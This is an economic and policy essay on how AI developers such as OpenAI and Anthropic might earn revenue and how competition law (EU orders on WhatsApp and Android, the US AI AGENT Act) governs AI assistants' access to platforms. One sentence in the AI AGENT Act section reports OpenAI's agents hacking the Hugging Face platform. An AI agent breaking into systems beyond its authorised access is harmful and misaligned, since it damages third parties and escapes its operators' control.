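Anthropic's public listing removes the problem of preferred shares, but the price is still volatile. On the first day the shares rose from $83 to almost $115, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion, and were back near $95 that afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The revenue needed to justify the price rose by more than a third and then lost over half of that increase within hours, though Anthropic's prospects presumably changed much less.

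### Income from advertising and results

Peterson counts subscriptions, business seats and API use as access sales. The first two seem unlikely to bring in enough revenue on their own. In February 2026 OpenAI had more than 50 million paying consumers and 9 million paying business users. If it had 200 million paying consumers and 100 million paying business users at about current list prices, they would bring in $52.8 billion a year. API customers would have to pay another $295 billion on the most favourable assumptions, or $1.27 trillion on the stricter ones.

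Advertising lets OpenAI earn money from people who don't pay for ChatGPT. Its advertising pilot reached an annual rate of more than $100 million in under six weeks, and the company told Forlini in December that the business was "scaling rapidly". Much of this revenue would come at the expense of Google, Meta and other companies that sell advertising, though some may come out of shops' margins if they have to pay more to be noticed. OpenAI already pays for the computing behind free answers, so its main extra expense is a sales operation. It would also lose trust if users suspected that advertisers influence the answers.

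A provider can also charge for results. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, proposed this for scientific work in January 2026, along with licences and intellectual-property agreements. Suppose a shop uses an AI agent for customer service and pays the provider $1 for each request the agent resolves. The agent attempts 100 requests, at a computing cost to the provider of 20 cents each. If it resolves 60, the provider earns $60 and spends $20. If it resolves 15, the provider loses $5. The provider also has to settle arguments about what counts as resolved.

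This income would come partly from customers, who would keep less of the saving, and partly from application firms that now buy tokens and sell finished work. Charging per result also gives a provider more reason to make its models efficient. When a provider sells tokens, a more efficient model can reduce its revenue. On a service run by the cloud company Vercel, OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but the value of those tokens at list prices rose by only about 15 percent. A provider that charges per result keeps the saving when the same result takes fewer tokens, at least until a competitor cuts its price.

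### Licences, stakes and service companies

If a model helps discover a drug, its provider could ask for research fees, payments at agreed milestones or a royalty on sales, all of which would reduce the drug company's profit. The provider avoids the cost of trials, but it may wait many years and usually get nothing. For example, if a candidate has a 10 percent chance of becoming a drug with $1 billion in annual sales, a 5 percent royalty is worth an expected $5 million a year. That is trivial for OpenAI unless it has a share in thousands of candidates.

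A developer can instead own the research, as Isomorphic Labs, a Google DeepMind spin-off, does with its drug candidates. The developer would keep the profit on any drug it sold itself, but would have to pay for testing, approval and marketing. Anthropic reportedly bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio in 2026, which gives it researchers but no known drug candidate.

A model provider that owns a stake in another company gets part of that company's profit, which would otherwise go to the other owners. In December 2025 OpenAI took a stake of undisclosed size in Thrive Holdings, whose businesses provide accounting and IT services and plan to use AI in their work. If OpenAI owned 10 percent of a business with $1 billion in sales and $150 million in profit, its share of the profit would be $15 million a year, compared with $100 million for 10 percent of sales. The stake would cost little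 to hold, but OpenAI would have to give money or engineers' time to acquire it.

Service companies compete directly with consultancies and with application firms that install their own products. In May 2026 OpenAI set up a company it controls, the OpenAI Deployment Company, to install AI in businesses and redesign their work around it. The outside investors reportedly get a minimum return of 17.5 percent, with a cap on their profits. According to an earlier report, OpenAI guaranteed their exit after five years. Peterson doesn't treat the 17.5 percent as an annual rate, so it is hard to estimate how much profit will be left for OpenAI.

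Anthropic has helped create a similar company with Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs, and reportedly holds a minority stake. It has also set aside $100 million to train 10,000 engineers who build AI systems with customers.

This work takes many skilled people, and even a very large service business would be small relative to the valuations. Accenture produced $10.9 billion of cash in its 2025 financial year, and OpenAI would need about 30 times as much in the stricter case. Services would also lower the average margin. With a discount rate of 15 percent and a final margin of 15 percent, close to Accenture's, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need $4.85 trillion in revenue to justify Peterson's original valuations, nearly all of the $5 trillion pool.

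A provider may still want to offer services at a low profit because they help to sell tokens. Suppose it charges $1 million to redesign a bank's loan department and spends $950,000 doing so. If the bank then buys $500,000 of access a year and half of that is profit, the provider earns $250,000 from access in the first year, five times its $50,000 profit on the project. Token sales are therefore a better reason for the Deployment Company than consulting profit. This should worry independent consultancies, which cannot make up for low project profits by selling tokens.

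### Ginkgo and Figure

Ginkgo Bioworks, an OpenAI partner that runs an automated biology laboratory, illustrates when a company can rely on an outside model. GPT-5 proposed experiments for making proteins, and Ginkgo's laboratory carried them out. The two companies reported that this cut the production cost of one protein by 40 percent. Ginkgo now sells a reaction mix that came out of the work. OpenAI may be entitled to a royalty, but the companies have not published any such terms.

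Figure, which makes humanoid robots, had also worked with OpenAI but left in February 2025 to build its own models. It said that OpenAI's remit was too broad and that a robot needs a model developed specifically for it. Peterson uses a 2005 theory by Jacobides and Sidney Winter to explain the contrast. In that theory, the boundary between firms depends on what each does better and how much it costs them to coordinate. OpenAI and Ginkgo could divide the work clearly, with GPT-5 proposing experiments and Ginkgo's laboratory running them. Figure would have needed OpenAI to keep adapting its model as the robot changed.

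The explanation is sensible, although it rests on two cases and partly on Figure's own account. A robot maker might also leave because it doesn't want to depend on a supplier that could build robots itself.

Both cases give OpenAI little reason to expect more than access fees. Ginkgo could use GPT-5 easily because the division of labour was clear, but for the same reason it should be able to switch easily to another model that proposes good experiments. Figure needed close adaptation, which could have made OpenAI hard to replace but also gave Figure a reason to do the work itself. OpenAI would have a stronger claim to a royalty if only its model could find the result and the partner could use the result without changing the model. It would also have to agree the terms before the partner knew the result.

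## How ecosystems fail their members, and what competition law can do

An orchestrator can sometimes take a larger share just by changing its rules, whereas a model provider that wants a royalty needs its partner's agreement. In October 2025 Meta, which owns WhatsApp, barred companies whose main product is an AI assistant from WhatsApp's service for businesses, but kept its own assistant in the app. Meta later offered to let competitors back in for a fee (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Teresa Ribera, the European Union's competition chief, called that fee "not economically sustainable for competitors".

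### Functional and distributional failures

The 2024 article by Jacobides and colleagues distinguishes two kinds of ecosystem failure. In a *functional failure*, the members create less value together than their skills and resources would allow. They may build incompatible versions of a shared technology or fail to agree on a standard. An ecosystem without an orchestrator may also decide too slowly when the technology changes.

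AI agents and websites are a current example. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (Pattison, Boulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an arms race in which websites try to detect and block agents, often secretly, while developers look for ways around the blocks. Both sides spend money, and the user gets an unreliable service. Websites have some reason to be wary, since much automated traffic comes from companies copying their content, but they seldom distinguish this traffic from agents sent by customers.

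In a *distributional failure*, some members capture too little value for what they contribute because others exploit their position. The orchestrator is often responsible, as when a hotel booking site ranks hotels by the fees they pay. Complementors can also be responsible. After hackers broke the protection on Apple's iOS code, new developers could copy existing apps more easily, and developers became less willing to share knowledge with one another.

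Meta's fee looks like a distributional failure. Suppose an assistant earns $2 a month from each WhatsApp user and spends $1.50 on computing. If Meta charges 1 cent a message and each user exchanges 100 messages, the assistant loses 50 cents per user. If competing assistants leave as a result, WhatsApp users have less choice, and the failure becomes functional too. Jacobides and colleagues expect distributional failures to become functional ones often, because complementors who think their share is unfair invest less in the next period.

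The definition is hard to apply because it does not specify how to measure a contribution. The obvious measure, added value, is zero for identical applications competing for one customer. By that measure, a provider that takes everything from them would seem to take no more than it is due, even if it had deliberately made them interchangeable.

### Why success and failure have the same causes

Jacobides and colleagues trace both kinds of failure to the features that make ecosystems succeed. A common interface lets thousands of developers work without negotiating with one another, but whoever controls it can change the terms after developers have invested. Specialised investments increase the value that members create together, but also make it expensive to leave. A console's reputation for good games attracts players, but late-arriving developers can exploit that reputation by releasing poor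 games. Even removing a bottleneck has a drawback, since it makes somebody's scarce product ordinary and weakens the incentive to invest in the next one.

A rule that takes control away from an orchestrator may also take away the coordination that members need. Jacobides and colleagues are sceptical of decentralised ecosystems for this reason. But they also cite Rietveld and others, who found that orchestrators take more from complementors as their platforms become dominant. An ecosystem may therefore survive because it is hard to dislodge rather than because it works well.

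### What a test of one market can miss

A competition authority usually begins by defining a market, the set of products that customers treat as substitutes. It often tests this definition by asking whether a single seller of all these products could profitably raise the price by 5 or 10 percent. It then examines shares and prices within that market.

Suppose a phone maker's own assistant is worth $7 a month to a user. An independent assistant is worth $10 if it can act inside other apps, but only $4 if the phone maker prevents this. Both are free. The phone maker can keep the user by restricting the better assistant, and the user then loses $3 a month in value. No price has changed, and the phone maker may have only a small share of the market for assistants.

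Jacobides and the competition lawyer Ioannis Lianos argued in 2021 that antitrust tools focused on one market at a time cannot deal with such abuses, and that the law should address an orchestrator's power directly. The 2024 article recommends looking separately at what the platform lets users do, what rules the ecosystem imposes and how the orchestrator makes money. An authority that examined the phone maker's rules would find the restriction, even though it does not show up in the phone maker's prices.

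Lianos, Eller and Kleinschmitt, in *Towards a Legal Theory of Digital Ecosystems*, reject the idea that an orchestrator's private rules are a natural and superior form of order. They also think critics who see only power in these rules overlook how much an ecosystem needs them. They propose combining private and public governance. For instance, a phone maker might write the security requirements for assistants while a regulator checks that they are fair. The proposal is sensible but very general, and the difficult cases arise when the phone maker and the regulator disagree about security.

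The criticism of existing law is also slightly overstated. European competition law can prohibit a dominant firm from tying a second product to its main one, so authorities already look at two markets together. The European Commission, which enforces that law, took this approach when it fined Google in 2018 for requiring phone makers to install its search app and browser to get its app store. But the tying rule applies only if the firm is dominant in at least one market. A company with fairly strong positions in phones, computers and cloud services might escape it without being dominant in any of them, even if the links between its products made all three hard to leave.

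### How AI is priced and who benefits

Looking at one market can also give the wrong impression of who gains from AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, 2025) studies how AI pricing affects welfare in the industries that use AI, where the form of the price matters as well as its level.

Suppose customers buy 100 − p contract reviews a month at a price of p dollars, and each review costs a model provider $20 in computing. Application firms have no other costs.

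| What the provider charges | Application firms | Customer's price | Reviews sold | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 per review | Many, competing | $20 | 80 | $0 |
| $60 per review | Many, competing | $60 | 40 | $1,600 |
| $60 per review | One | $80 | 20 | $800 |
| $20 per review plus a fixed fee | One | $60 | 40 | Up to $1,600 |

A fixed fee doesn't raise the cost of an extra review, so the single application firm in the last row charges less than the one in the row above. But a fee of $1,600 would keep out a second application firm, while a charge per review lets a newcomer start small.

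An authority that examined only the application market in the second row would find many competitors and no excess profit, even though customers pay three times what the computing costs. If each review cost $62 in lawyers' time before AI, and competing firms charged that amount, then AI has cut the cost by $42, but the customer saves only $2 and the provider keeps the other $40.

### Duties to give access

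An access duty requires an orchestrator to let competitors or complementors use something it controls. In the EU, two such duties come from the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules in advance for "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that stand between businesses and consumers. The WhatsApp order comes from ordinary competition law.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
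| EU order on WhatsApp | Meta restores free access for competing AI assistants | Issued June 9, to last until June 2029 or the end of the investigation; Meta said it would appeal |
| EU decision on Android | Google opens features that its own AI uses | Adopted July 16, with most changes due in summer 2027; Google has appealed |
| EU decision on Google Search | Google shares anonymised search data | Adopted July 16, with sharing due from January 2027; Google has appealed |
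| US AI AGENT Act | Large platforms admit agents chosen by users | Introduced July 21; before a Senate committee |

According to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*, Google argued in both appeals that the decisions would weaken privacy and create security risks. An appeal to the EU's General Court doesn't automatically suspend a decision.

An orchestrator under pressure to give competitors access is likely to admit them on terms they can't afford, as Meta did when it replaced its ban with a fee. The Commission rejected the fee, Meta's arguments about technical strain, and its claim that assistants didn't need WhatsApp, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

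Meta also complained that OpenAI and other very large companies would get for free a service that many European businesses pay for. This objection has some force against OpenAI, which can reach people through its own app, but much less against small assistants such as Luzia and Zapia, which have no comparable way to reach users. The main economic risk is that free access gives Meta less reason to improve the service and its competitors less reason to find another route to customers.

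### Who certifies a competing assistant on Android

The Android decision goes further than the WhatsApp order. Users will be able to activate a competing assistant by voice, as they now do with Google's, and have it book a taxi in another app. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), 60 percent of EU users have an Android device.

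The final decision leaves Google more control than the April draft did. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, Google may reserve five features for assistants that pass a certification process. They include reading data from other apps and operating those apps for the user, which are among the most valuable things an assistant can do. Google, or an authority it approves, will certify the assistants. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has evidence of immediate harm to users.

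If Google took four months to review each new version of an assistant, and the assistant's developer released one every four months, the version on Android would always be one behind. The criteria are also vague enough to dispute, since an assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks". In an earlier decision on Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper could not be left to choose who benefits from this part of the DMA.

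Wolters Kluwer adds that the decision will be hard to enforce. Google has to publish fewer reports than under the draft, and in several places the Commission now requires a result instead of a specific programming interface. Outside developers can test an interface themselves and complain if it doesn't work, but the Commission has to investigate more itself when the requirement is a result.

Google's security argument has some merit, because an agent that can operate every app on a phone can do a lot of damage. But Google sells a competing assistant, so it is a poor choice to judge that risk. Zhang and Xu preferred independent auditors under public oversight in situations like this.

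### The AI AGENT Act

The American bill is closer to what Zhang and Xu proposed. Senator Mark Warner published a draft on June 29, 2026, and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The bill would let users appoint an agent to shop, manage accounts or post for them on large platforms. The platforms would have to admit the agent on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms" and give it access equivalent to that of their own agents.

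Agent makers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency. Independent bodies could certify them. A platform that turned an agent away would have to report this to the FTC, which could review the decision.

Under the bill, agents' makers would also owe their users a duty of loyalty and could not use users' data for advertising. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* describes a ban on "double agents", assistants that secretly serve the platform. The duty of loyalty should stop makers from selling their agents' recommendations to the highest bidder, which a right of access alone would not do.

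The bill has some large gaps. It provides for agents that enter through a separate interface, but not for those that work in the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. It also doesn't specify who pays when an agent misunderstands "a good hotel" and books a far more expensive one than the user wanted. When Warner introduced the bill, he cited the hacking of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. That incident supports the bill's security requirements, but it also shows why platforms might fear compulsory access. Unless Congress passes the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, someone will have to introduce it again.

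### Limits on self-preferencing

A ban on self-preferencing requires an orchestrator to treat competitors' products the same as its own. Italy's competition authority opened a case of this kind in July 2025, after Meta placed Meta AI in WhatsApp's search bar and users could not remove it. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), explains that the authority must show that messaging and the assistant are separate products, that Meta dominates messaging, that users have no real choice about getting both, and that the arrangement could exclude competitors.

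An orchestrator will probably respond by merging the products so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. For example, an assistant with its own icon is easy to remove, but it becomes harder to distinguish from the messaging app once it also searches messages and suggests replies. Apple's practice of building functions into the iPhone's operating system, which Leyden studied, shows that such merging is routine.

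The main risk of a ban is that it prevents useful combinations and weakens a company challenging the market leader. In the US search case against Google, Judge Amit Mehta refused to stop Google from favouring its Gemini models in the Chrome browser, because competitors promote their own AI in the same way. ICLE makes a similar argument about Meta AI, which had less than 1 percent of the market in January 2026, while ChatGPT had about 65 percent of chatbot traffic.

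That figure for Meta AI may be too low, because it seems to measure visits to chatbot websites. It would then miss people who use Meta AI inside WhatsApp, which is the use the Italian authority is investigating. Mehta's reasoning is stronger for Gemini, because ChatGPT was larger and its users could easily open it in Chrome. That reasoning would be weaker on a phone that gave only Google's assistant access to other apps.

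### Review of partnerships

Authorities can also review a partnership between a large technology company and an AI developer much as they would a merger. They might remove an exclusivity clause and leave the investment in place. Companies are likely to structure their deals to avoid triggering a review, for instance by buying a minority stake, licensing the technology or hiring the staff. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) spent more than a year reviewing Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and decided in March 2025 that the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation.

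The main risk is that developers lose money and computing they can't easily get elsewhere, which is also Barnett's objection. ICLE adds that authorities have been suspicious of large companies both for working with AI developers and for building their own AI, which leaves those companies no safe choice. This is a fair objection to a general presumption against either, but a weaker one to reviewing a particular term, such as the promise that OpenAI's leased site in Ohio will house almost exclusively Nvidia equipment.

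### Data portability and shared search data

Data portability lets users take their data to a competing service, which makes switching easier. It could matter a great deal for AI agents. According to a summary from Senator Warner's office (2026), the AI AGENT Act would let people change agents and keep their access to platforms and online communities.

An orchestrator can comply with a data portability rule by handing over a user's data while keeping what it has learned from them. A shopper might receive a list of her last 400 purchases, but not her old agent's conclusion that she dislikes noisy appliances and will pay more for fast delivery only in December. A good new agent could work out some of this from the list, so better AI makes portability more useful. The main risk of portability is to other people's privacy, as it is when an agent reads a user's messages.

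The EU decision on Google Search instead requires Google to supply data from many users directly to competitors. AI chatbots that offer search qualify, so the decision could help large AI companies as well as small search engines. Google may charge under a set formula and may first check whether a recipient poses serious security or privacy risks.

Google warned that this decision would cause "irreversible harm", according to Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026). If Google wins its appeal years from now, competitors will still have what they learned from the data. Sharing the data also puts privacy at risk, because rare searches are both the most useful to competitors and the most revealing about users. A small search engine sees few searches for an unusual disease in a particular village, but such a search may identify the person who made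 it. Removing rare searches would protect people but also remove much of what competitors need.

### Rules for one company at a time

Britain uses a more flexible system than the DMA. Under a law that took effect in January 2025, the CMA decides whether a company has "strategic market status" in a particular activity and then writes rules for that company. In October 2025 it gave this status to Google in general search and to both Apple and Google in mobile platforms. The search decision covers Google's AI-written answers but not its Gemini assistant, which the CMA said it would keep under review. In January 2026 the CMA proposed rules that would let publishers keep their material out of those AI answers.

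The CMA can therefore add a new AI service or drop an outdated rule without waiting for new legislation. A designated company will probably negotiate hard over each rule, since it will usually know more about its own product than the CMA does. A case-by-case system also gives complementors less certainty about what they can demand.

The DMA covers AI inside a gatekeeper's listed services, such as Android, but a standalone assistant like ChatGPT doesn't clearly fit any listed category. Jacobides and colleagues point out that the DMA identifies gatekeepers by size, not by their position in an ecosystem. A fast-growing agent could therefore control many shops' access to customers before the rules applied to it.

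### The case for waiting

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) thinks regulators are treating AI too much like older platforms. Network effects are weaker in AI, new developers keep finding investors, and leaders lose market share quickly. ChatGPT's share of chatbot traffic fell from about 86 percent in the year to March 2025 to about 65 percent in January 2026. A regulator that acts early in such a market may misjudge which firms have lasting power or lock in a design that the industry would soon have abandoned.

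Early rules can also protect incumbents because larger companies can spread the cost of compliance over more users. If certification costs an agent maker $500,000, that is $5 per user for a start-up with 100,000 users and 5 cents for a company with 10 million. The AI AGENT Act's ban on using data for advertising might have a similar effect, because it would push new agents towards subscriptions while established companies can afford to give theirs away.

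These arguments are good reasons to leave prices and designs in the model market alone, but they are less convincing about WhatsApp and Android, because ChatGPT can lose about a quarter of its share without any change in who controls the phone or the messaging app. *Foundation Models and Generative AI Applications* (2025) similarly finds the greatest danger of lock-in downstream, especially where AI is part of a phone's operating system, and recommends rules set in advance alongside competition law.

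Waiting can also take a long time. The Commission fined Google over Android in July 2018, but the EU's highest court did not dismiss the last appeal against the €4.1 billion fine until July 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google loses final appeal over record €4.1 billion EU Android fine*). The WhatsApp order came about eight months after Meta changed its terms. If the investigation clears Meta, the company can start charging again, but a small assistant provider that has gone out of business is unlikely to return.
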